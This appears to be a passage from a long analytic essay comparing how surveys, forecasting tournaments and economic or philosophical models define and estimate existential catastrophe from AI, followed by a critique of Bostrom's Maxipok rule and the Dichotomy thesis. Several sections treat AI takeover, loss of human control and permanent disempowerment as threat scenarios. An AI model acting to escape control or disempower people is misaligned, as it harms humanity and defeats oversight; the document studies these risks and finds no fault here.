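Anyone estimating how likely these futures are must first turn the categories into questions that others can answer. Survey designers use verbal scales and counts of deaths, while modellers use lists and trees of scenarios. Their choices affect which futures fall into the worst category and how probable people say that category is.

### A scale from extremely good to extremely bad

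The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. One question asks them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity:

- Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing
- On balance good
- More or less neutral
- On balance bad
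- Extremely bad, such as human extinction

The survey question is about the impact of AI, not the value of the future, so its scale doesn't exactly match the three classes, even though it appears to run from existential catastrophes through ambivalent outcomes to good ones. If humanity would have flourished for a million years without advanced AI and does equally well with it, the impact is neutral even though the future is wonderful. Respondents also have to weigh goods against bads to judge the impact "on balance", so they can give the same answer for a mixed future and a dull one.

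*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers took in late 2023. Respondents gave an extremely bad impact a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 38% of them gave it at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

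### Extinction or disempowerment

The survey also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
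| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet respondents gave higher probabilities on average when the question mentioned control. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey found a similar gap. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

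The mean probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" on the five-point scale was 9%, against 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment in the general question. The first figure should be the higher one, because "extremely bad" seems to cover extinction, disempowerment and other terrible outcomes, and the five-point question also assumes that the machines will exist. Grace and colleagues emphasise that the answers are close, and suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" may come from extinction and disempowerment. The medians fit this explanation better than the means do.

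Dividing 100% among five options may lead people to put less on the worst one than they would if asked about it alone. Some respondents may also think disempowerment need not be extremely bad. Someone who expects a 6% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of comfortable life under AI rule could consistently answer 16% when asked about extinction or disempowerment and 6% when asked about extremely bad outcomes.

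Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods, noting that the median answer to each of the four questions about extremely bad outcomes was 5% or 10%. Researchers who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come from people already worried about AI. These medians are good evidence that the result is robust, but they don't show that respondents agree about what counts as disempowerment.

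Other changes in wording can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are probably more used to numbers than the average graduate, but nobody knows how much this reduces the effect.

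### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis included 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

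The mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, although comparing the new mean with the 9% from the five-point scale would make concern appear to have doubled. The median did double, but many people answer in round numbers, so it can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. The survey is also a weak guide to current opinion, since the answers were more than 18 months old at publication and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

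*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because language models learn from much of the same text, possibly including reports of these surveys.

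The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a slightly different definition in a survey of 50 researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper asked about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low or thought too little was known to estimate it. A loss of control over the future could include a voluntary handover to a benevolent AI, which some respondents might not consider disempowerment.

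### Counting deaths and damage

Numerical thresholds leave less room for interpretation. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

Other studies use much lower thresholds. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study led by MIT FutureTech in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey about events causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

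| Threshold | Deadline | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk, without further safeguards |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% (experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) |
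| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that the earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3%. But this was only the experts' median, about eight times the median for superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

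The word "catastrophe" covers very different events in these studies. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times the MIT study's threshold of one million deaths. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also meet the MIT study's definition, although the world might recover within a few years.

Even the strictest thresholds do not match the idea of a ruined future. A plague that killed 11% of humanity would be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition even if civilisation recovered and reached a near-best future. If AI killed 9% of the population in every five-year period for a century, and births replaced only the people who died of other causes, humanity would shrink by 85% without meeting the definition.

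A death count also misses Human reserve and Locked dictatorship, unless they begin with mass killing. However, a reserve of only 4,000 comfortable people would count as human extinction in the tournament. Happy successors would too, because the definition counts only humans. Common-sense utopia and Divided cosmos don't meet either threshold, so the happy future gets the same classification as the one that is partly full of suffering.

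### Questions about the very long run

The Forecasting Research Institute used a broader definition in a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse of civilisation that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. It counted civilisation as collapsed if yearly world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below one million.

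The concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer when asked whether, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause human extinction, a fall in population of at least half, or a world in which people typically rated their own lives below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%.

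The later question changed both the deadline and the range of bad outcomes, and either change, or both, could explain the narrower gap. Some sceptics may have expected the same dangers to arrive more slowly. Others may have thought extinction very unlikely but misery fairly likely.

A definition based on how people rate their lives includes some futures that one based on deaths leaves out. It would include a Locked dictatorship with miserable subjects, even a rich and populous one. But the comfortable residents of Human reserve might rate their lives at 8, and so might people whose dictator had trained them to be content, so the definition could miss both futures.

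### Scenario trees and endpoints

The economists Growiec and Prettner sort futures by their causes in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They compare scenarios with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If this AI arrives and shares human goals, it produces "cornucopia", a fully automated economy that maximises human welfare over the long run. If its goals differ, humans may die out at once or later. Delayed extinction could result from a random event, or from the AI learning something new or gaining a new ability. Their definition of existential risk also includes worlds where humans survive in a drastically worse condition and can never rebuild a civilisation.

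In this model, AI takes over the main decisions even in cornucopia. Growiec and Prettner expect companies and governments to hand decisions to AI irreversibly, because relying on slower human judgement would put them at a disadvantage. Christiano included every AI takeover in his total probability of a ruined future, but he used "takeover" only for AI systems that don't share our values. Two forecasters who define "AI takeover" differently could therefore give it probabilities of 20% and 80% while agreeing about how likely AI is to treat people well.

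Growiec and Prettner then use the model to work out how much risk a planner who cares about human welfare would accept in return for faster growth. In a simplified version, suppose a future without transformative AI is worth 1, cornucopia is worth *V*, and extinction is worth 0. Building the AI is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 1/*V*. If abundance can raise human welfare by at most 5%, so that *V* is 1.05, the limit is a risk of about 4.8%. If *V* is 100, it is 99%. This helps explain why Growiec and Prettner find that their planner may refuse to build transformative AI unless the benefit people get from consumption can grow without limit.

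Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, don't estimate probabilities. They divide existential outcomes into three endpoints, which can overlap:

- Human extinction: every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, along with any realistic way to regain it. People may still be alive and prosperous.

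A sudden catastrophe reaches these endpoints when AI causes serious harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to recover. Gradual disempowerment reaches them through a different sequence, which doesn't require a disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step. Showing that AI could disable the world's power grids would not establish that it could kill everyone, since people live in many places and some might adapt. Handing decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment if people can still reverse the arrangement. Distinguishing the paths also helps in choosing safeguards. Seed stores and shelters might help people recover from a collapse, but they would not help a prosperous population that had forgotten how to govern itself.

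### Named worlds

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak proposed a simpler tree in 2023, with five worlds. In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls. If progress continues but civilisation remains recognisable, the good outcome is Futurama and the bad one is AI-Dystopia. If AI transforms civilisation beyond recognition, the good outcome is Singularia and the bad one is Paperclipalypse, in which humanity dies out.

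The tree classes every world except AI-Fizzle as good or bad, so it has no middle category for a society that is very rich but rather unjust. It also has no obvious place for Human reserve, where civilisation is no longer recognisable but AI has neither served humanity's goals nor exterminated humanity.

The physicist Max Tegmark gave a longer list in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes 12 situations that might follow the race towards superintelligence:

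- Humans live alongside superintelligent AI in a libertarian utopia where property rights keep the peace, under a benevolent dictator, under a protector god that hides its influence, or as the animals of a zookeeper.
- People limit superintelligence, either with a gatekeeper AI that prevents anyone from building another one or by confining an "enslaved god".
- AI replaces humanity, as conquerors who get rid of us or as descendants whom we are proud of.
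- Nobody builds superintelligence. Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds may share an egalitarian utopia that has abolished property, a surveillance state may forbid the research (1984), people may return to simpler technology (reversion), or humanity may destroy itself first.

Tegmark compares these scenarios by asking whether humans exist and are in control, safe and happy, and whether anything is conscious. He doesn't combine the answers into one score, so people who disagree about whether freedom matters more than safety can use the same list. However, the list doesn't show which scenarios are existential.

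### The seven futures in each scheme

The table places each example in the category that fits it best. A dash means that the scheme has no category for that example, or that the description doesn't determine its category.

| Future | Five-point scale | Tournament death counts | Growiec and Prettner | Three endpoints | Five worlds | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | Extremely bad | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Paperclipalypse | Self-destruction |
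| Squiggle world | Extremely bad | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Paperclipalypse | Conquerors |
| Human reserve | – | – | – | Disempowerment | – | Zookeeper or benevolent dictator |
| Happy successors | Extremely bad | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction | – | Descendants or conquerors |
| Locked dictatorship | On balance or extremely bad | – | – | Disempowerment, if one ruler is not "humanity" | AI-Dystopia | Enslaved god or 1984 |
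| Common-sense utopia | Extremely good | – | Cornucopia | – | Futurama or Singularia | Libertarian or egalitarian utopia |
| Divided cosmos | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The schemes all count Empty world and Squiggle world as extinction, since humans are gone and nothing of value replaces them. Most also count Happy successors as extinction, because they measure what happens to humans. Only Tegmark's list has a category for welcome replacements.

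None of the schemes has a category for Divided cosmos. They describe one fate for everybody, which is reasonable for a single planet over a century but works badly when there is flourishing in some galaxies and suffering in others. They also don't distinguish a near-best future from Common-sense utopia.

### The same futures, different probabilities of doom

People often call their estimate of the risk p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Growiec and Prettner say that it typically refers to human extinction within this century, but people also use it for other outcomes. Suppose several forecasters agree on the following probabilities:

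| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Empty world | 3% |
| Squiggle world | 4% |
| Happy successors | 6% |
| Human reserve | 12% |
| Locked dictatorship | 10% |
| Common-sense utopia | 35% |
| Divided cosmos | 10% |
| Near-best future | 20% |

A forecaster who defines doom as human extinction adds up the first three rows and reports 13%, while one who doesn't mind being replaced by happy minds reports 7%. Including permanent AI rule over living humans raises the 13% to 25%, and also including the dictatorship raises it to 35%. A totalist might instead count every future that achieves almost none of the best feasible value. If the happy successors make good use of the universe and Divided cosmos keeps a fair share of its value, the totalist excludes both but includes Common-sense utopia, for a total of 64%. The answers range from 7% to 64% even though the forecasters agree on how likely each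 outcome is.

Different deadlines and conditions can widen the range further. If transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, one person may report the 20% conditional risk and another the 14% overall risk.

Public statements in September 2026 differed in all these ways. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without naming a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk"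 that humans would soon lose control irreversibly, which could happen without anyone dying.

Summaries can easily lose these details. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which would end about six years earlier.

Similar numbers can be just as misleading. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is close to the fourth survey's median of 10%, but his was for everyone dying within ten years. A researcher who answered 10% in the survey might have had in mind a future in which no one dies but humans one day lose power to AI permanently.

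## Whether the three categories form a coherent partition

Forecasters who agree on the probability of every outcome can still report very different chances of doom, which raises the question of whether "existential", "ambivalent" and "good" are sound categories. This is separate from whether the categories help people make decisions. Sorting library books by weight would be consistent but wouldn't help readers find them. Doctors sort pain into mild, moderate and severe to help them choose a drug, even though these categories have no exact boundaries.

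For the three categories to form a coherent partition, the items they classify should all be of one kind, no item should belong to two categories, every item should belong to at least one, and the cut-offs between categories should not be arbitrary.

### Events and histories

As people ordinarily use the labels, the three categories don't sort a single kind of item. People usually apply "existential" to events, judged by the probabilities at the time, and "good" to whole histories, judged by how they turn out. Suppose a rebellion overthrows the regime in Locked dictatorship after thirty years, and humanity reaches a future worth 0.95 of the best feasible one. The takeover was still an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition, but the whole history is near-best. Calling the rebellion an existential eucatastrophe describes the events well, but it doesn't determine which category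 the history belongs to.

A simple model from Greaves helps show that sorting only events would not classify outcomes either. Suppose the future is worth 100 if advanced AI shares human values, 10 if it does not, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. With a 40% chance of success, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. Success would raise it by 54, which is more than the original 46, so success counts as a eucatastrophe. Failure would lower it by 36, or 78%, so failure counts as a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss. Anything that makes success more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

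If the chance of success were 99%, the expected value would already be 99.1. Success would add only 0.9 and would no longer be a eucatastrophe, although it would lead to the same world. An event's label therefore depends on what people could expect beforehand, even when the value of the outcome is the same.

The simplest repair is to sort only histories, by their value. A history is existential if its value is below a low cut-off, good if it is above a high one, and ambivalent otherwise. The dictatorship that fell after thirty years then belongs to a good history. But nobody can apply the labels with certainty until history ends. Until then, people can only assign a probability to each category, as they would for Locked dictatorship.

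Another fix is to sort present situations by their expected value, which people can estimate in advance. But this would put an equal chance of paradise or extinction in the same category as certain mediocrity. Uncertain outcomes cause the same confusion in the ambivalent category.

### Overlaps and gaps

The same future can fall into two categories if each category has its own measure. A comfortable society that never leaves Earth is good by comparison with the present. A totalist who compares it with the best feasible future may call it existential, because it achieves almost none of the available value. To prevent overlaps, a person has to place both cut-offs on one scale, which means choosing a single way of valuing futures. Each moral view then has its own partition, so a totalist and someone who cares only about suffering can both sort futures consistently and still disagree about whether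 a particular future is good or existential.

The middle category can also cause overlaps. Suppose 97% of the cosmos flourishes and 3% is full of suffering. If "ambivalent" means "containing large goods and large bads", this future is ambivalent because of its contents and may also be good because of its total value. Defining "ambivalent" as whatever remains after the other two categories avoids this overlap.

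A remainder category also gives every history a place, including one that does not qualify as good because it cannot be ranked against a future at the upper cut-off. However, adding "other" would complete any list, so we learn little from this kind of completeness about what the items have in common.

Sorting histories by value closes one gap by covering those in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it. Greaves notes that it is natural to call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but not humanity's failure ever to build one. A value-based scheme groups such a history with others of equal value, whatever caused them.

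### Vague and arbitrary cut-offs

The size of loss that counts as existential is vague, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary, because there is no strong reason to prefer it to a slightly higher or lower one. Vagueness and arbitrariness are different problems. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A fairground ride's minimum height of 140 centimetres is exact but arbitrary, because 139 or 141 might have worked as well.

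Greaves accepts the vagueness because the ordinary concept is vague too. That is a good defence of using the word, but a decision rule that depends on the boundary needs a stronger defence. Suppose a history is existential if its value is below 0.1 and good if its value is above 0.9. One policy raises the value of the future from 0.09 to 0.11, and another raises it from 0.11 to 0.89. The second gain is 39 times as large, but someone who counted only escapes from the existential category would wrongly choose the first policy, because the second starts and ends in the ambivalent category.

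A vague boundary does more harm when more of the likely futures lie near it. If futures are spread evenly in value between 0 and 1, moving the lower cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 reclassifies 40% of them. If instead 48% of futures are worth less than 0.05, 48% are worth more than 0.95, and the other 4% are spread evenly between, the same move reclassifies fewer than 2%.

One critic of the field's terminology suggests using categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, rather than mainly in size, like hills and mountains. By that standard, three categories would be natural if futures formed three clusters. One defense of the best-known decision rule based on existential catastrophe, however, is that futures form two clusters.

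### Maxipok

Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an OK outcome. He offered it to anyone acting out of impartial concern. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, addressed to totalists who are neutral about risk, had said that minimising existential risk was priority "number one, two, three and four". Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

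In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi test the rule by splitting an action's effect into two parts. They compare the action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the same quantities if the person takes the action. If a catastrophe leaves a value of 0, the action's overall impact is

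(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

They apply this to a case called Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups threaten everyone on Earth. A powerful world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

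| | No world government | Strong world government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 99% | 100% |
| Value if humanity survives | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government therefore makes the future worse by 4 overall, but Maxipok recommends it because it makes survival more likely.

The example shows that the rule can fail, but its numbers are assumed. The government would be worth forming if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. It might also be worth forming to remove a smaller risk that recurred. If the risk were 1% in each of ten centuries, humanity would have only about a 90% chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If nearly all the value came after that period, a guaranteed 95 would be better than a 90% chance of 100.

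The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad, which is a serious simplification for anyone worried about futures worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a policy raises its value from −100 to 0 without making it less likely. The policy adds 10 to the expected value of the future, but neither existential impact nor trajectory impact includes this gain.

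### What Dichotomy would have to mean

MacAskill and Assadi's more precise version of Maxipok applies only to the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. Any action close to the best in overall impact must be almost as close to the best in existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

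They think the main defence of this claim is Dichotomy, the view that possible futures form two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, with little between them. They measure a future's value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy also holds that no available action can move a future into the space between the clusters.

If Dichotomy is true, changing the future within a cluster achieves little, and large gains come from moving probability from the low cluster to the high one. But the clusters have to be very narrow. The two possible values in Strong World Government, 95 and 100, could both belong to a high cluster, and following Maxipok would still lead to the wrong choice. The government changes the probability of survival by one percentage point and the value of survival by five. So a gap of 100 between clusters is not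 enough to support the rule if people can only slightly change the chance of crossing it. MacAskill and Assadi therefore add the assumption, which they do not challenge, that people can meaningfully change the total probability of catastrophe.

Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight, because a dictator with permanent control of the world might want to make it as good as possible, as bad as possible or anything in between. There are three main ways to argue that futures would cluster anyway.

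### Convergence on the best

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. Surviving civilisations could also reach similar outcomes that fall short of the ideal, if cultural evolution pushed them all towards the same kind of society.

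An immortal dictator is the obvious counterexample, since such a ruler could learn what is morally best and not care. Even if moral knowledge forced people to act on it, a ruler who liked their present aims could avoid learning it. Cultural evolution does not convincingly rule out these differences, because a dictator with no rivals would face little competitive pressure, and advanced societies might understand such pressures well enough to resist them together.

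A more sophisticated argument for convergence relies on wealth. Suppose a person's utility is

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goals. Each extra unit spent on themselves adds less than the one before, while moral spending keeps adding at the same rate. Even a faint wish to do good will eventually win.

For example, let *f*(*x*) = 100 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) = 0.001*y*. An extra unit spent on oneself adds 100/*x*, and an extra unit spent on moral goals adds 0.001. The two are equal when *x* reaches 100,000. Someone with 50,000 units therefore spends everything on themselves, while someone with a billion units spends only 100,000 on themselves and gives the other 99.99% to moral goals. If future people are enormously rich, nearly all resources might go to moral goals.

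MacAskill and Assadi answer that selfish wishes can also grow without limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many galaxies as they can. Competition can have the same effect. One person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they succeed, but if many people want this, they will keep trying to overtake one another. Even people who sincerely spend on moral grounds could choose a mistaken cause, such as building endless temples to their god.

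One commenter on the essay replied that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, might come to agree as they share information. This would not happen if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another wanted to help cows, since there may be no fact that would settle their dispute. On this view, convergence depends on how many powerful people have an open-ended wish to do right. Nobody knows how common that wish will be, and people also need similar starting beliefs for shared information to bring them to agreement.

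*Beyond Maxipok* defends a narrower kind of convergence, which applies to great futures but not necessarily to every society that survives. Reaching a great future requires too many correct decisions to get there by luck, so any great future probably has a systematic process for making good decisions. Such a process would get nearly everything right, so great futures would be similar in value and much better than the rest. Surviving societies without a good process could end up elsewhere.

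The weak point is the inference that a good process will lead to a nearly perfect result. Suppose a society makes 50 crucial decisions, has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and loses half the remaining value with each mistake. It has about a 61% chance of making no mistakes and a 31% chance of making exactly one, which leaves a future with half the maximum value. Even a very reliable process would produce many futures of intermediate value. Nearly perfect results would be much more likely if the process could find and reverse its own mistakes, but some of these decisions are important because people cannot reverse them.

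### A low ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if value is bounded and most surviving societies come close to the maximum. Common-sense utopia does so on the bounded curve used earlier, with a score of 0.8.

The ceiling would have to be neither too high nor too low. If it were too high, many surviving societies would remain far below it. If it were so low that the world had almost reached it already, there would be little to gain from avoiding extinction and surviving into the far future.

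As the example of distant aliens showed, a ceiling on total value also makes the worth of an action today depend on unrelated lives, including those in ancient societies. Limiting only the value humanity adds from now on would avoid this, but such views have the problems already described.

A limit on how good the future can be also does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. If larger hells keep getting worse, futures with negative value can differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible future less terrible may be extremely valuable. The commenter who argued that sharing information could bring people to agree thought such futures unlikely, because beings who prefer death to life could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that somebody creates to threaten altruists. But there may be other exceptions, since people who own digital minds could prevent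 them from switching themselves off, and farmed animals already have no such choice.

### The best use of resources

The remaining defence of Dichotomy, which needs neither convergence nor a ceiling, supposes that whatever produces the most value per unit of resources is thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to make. MacAskill and Assadi call it "valorium". If simple hedonism is true, it might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that fills space with valorium would then have an extremely good future, and one that makes something else would have a future worth almost nothing by comparison.

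MacAskill and Assadi define the claim as true if typical positive uses of resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the near-best uses. The relevant comparison is between the best use of resources and the uses that future people are likely to choose, because people can aim at the rare arrangements of matter they want, as they do when they build aircraft. The claim therefore can't be supported just by observing that nearly every arrangement of matter is worthless.

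Some experiences may be far better than others, even if increasing a stimulus adds little pleasure. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that the same is true of pleasure. A second scoop of ice cream may add little to the first, while holding a newborn child is vastly better than any amount of ice cream.

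MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with a gamble. The gamble offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than 1,000 times as good as the best ones they have had, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Most people would probably prefer the guarantee.

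They might simply dislike risk, so another version involves no risk. The alternative to the ten good years is now three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. This alternative contains more value only if each moment of the three days is more than about 1,200 times as good as a moment of the ten good years. To MacAskill and Assadi, the ten good years still seem better, or at least not clearly worse.

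Such intuitions come from people who have never had the best possible experience. They may also reflect how humans evolved. An animal can be killed within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can improve those chances by as much. This could explain why terrible pain is easier to cause than equally intense joy. Minds with a different origin might not have this asymmetry. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people should be agnostic about how much better valorium would be, which seems right given how little anyone knows about such minds.

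### Dividing the cosmos

The future could have an intermediate value even if valorium is thousands of times better than everything else, because different groups could control different parts of space. If people who make valorium control 20% of the resources and the rest goes to nearly worthless projects, the future is worth about 0.2. Raising their share to 21% adds 0.01, which is enormous on a cosmic scale but does not drastically change humanity's prospects. The same applies if each person divides their wealth between doing good and other aims.

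The same commenter suggested that division could support Dichotomy if there were a vast number of groups. Suppose each of 10,000 equal territories has an independent 20% chance of making valorium. The share that makes it will almost always be between 19% and 21%, so nearly all surviving futures will have about the same value. With only five territories, the share could easily be 0%, 20% or 40%.

This correction is useful because division does not automatically spread futures out. But the territories would probably not be independent. They might inherit laws, AI systems or moral beliefs from a few societies on Earth, and changing these could raise the 20% chance everywhere. Human action would then move the high-value cluster, which Dichotomy rules out.

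*Beyond Maxipok* says that a divided cosmos could produce futures between the clusters, but predicts that trade would make them less likely. Trade could help groups that want different things. If one group cares only about distant stars and another only about its home planet, both can get most of what they want. But if both want the same galaxy for incompatible purposes, it is less clear how trade would bring the future close to either extreme.

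### Averaging over uncertainty

Uncertainty about these arguments also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that every future is worth either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance that the values of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should then put half their probability on futures with intermediate values. Being unsure about Dichotomy therefore leads to a distribution without two sharp clusters.

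MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the calculation even if unlikely. They examine each of the three defences for a reason to expect these higher stakes.

The reason for convergence might be that people will converge on the good only if objective moral truths exist, and that little is at stake if there are none. But people could ignore objective truths, or arrange never to hear about them. The same commenter added that many philosophers who deny such truths still think helping the poor matters just as much.

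There is no good reason to expect higher stakes if value has a low ceiling. Comparing value between moral theories requires a common unit, and philosophers disagree about how to choose one. MacAskill and Assadi try several methods, such as setting the gap between the best possible outcome and an outcome worth nothing to be the same size in every theory. None of these methods makes the best outcomes better under a reasonable ceiling than without one.

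The case for higher stakes is stronger for valorium. If stubbing a toe is equally bad on every theory, the stakes are higher on a theory where the best things are thousands of times better. But suppose someone gives a 9% probability to a view on which the best use is 1,000 times as good as typical uses, and 0.9% to a view on which it is 100,000 times as good. Multiplying the probabilities by the ratios gives 90 and 900, so the less likely view has ten times the influence. A still more extreme view could have even more influence, and so on without end. Anyone who doesn't want the most extreme theory to decide everything therefore has a reason to distrust this defense of Dichotomy.

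### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Another commenter thought the essay had attacked too strong a version of Maxipok, which Bostrom called a rule of thumb at best. Such a rule is bound to fail sometimes, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. Strong World Government proves that exceptions are possible, but it doesn't show how to recognise them or that looking for them would work better than following Maxipok.

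The commenter also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, about things that could be locked in, would predictably affect the long-run value of civilisation, and would move it away from the best outcomes. On this version, most of them would leave a future less than 10% as good as one without the lock-in, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves.

This would change the verdict in cases like Strong World Government. If the government reduced the value of the future by 95% instead of 5%, forming it would replace a 1% risk of catastrophe with a certain catastrophe. Maxipok would then correctly rule out forming it. Maxipok would still ignore small permanent losses, but this does little harm if such losses are rare.

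The commenter offered this as an intuition and allowed for exceptions, such as an equal split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not. The idea that one serious moral mistake could eliminate most of the future's value gives the intuition some support. But even if mild lock-ins are rare, they could deserve priority if people can influence them more easily. The weaker Dichotomy therefore makes Maxipok a more reasonable default, but it does not show that altruists can ignore everything else.

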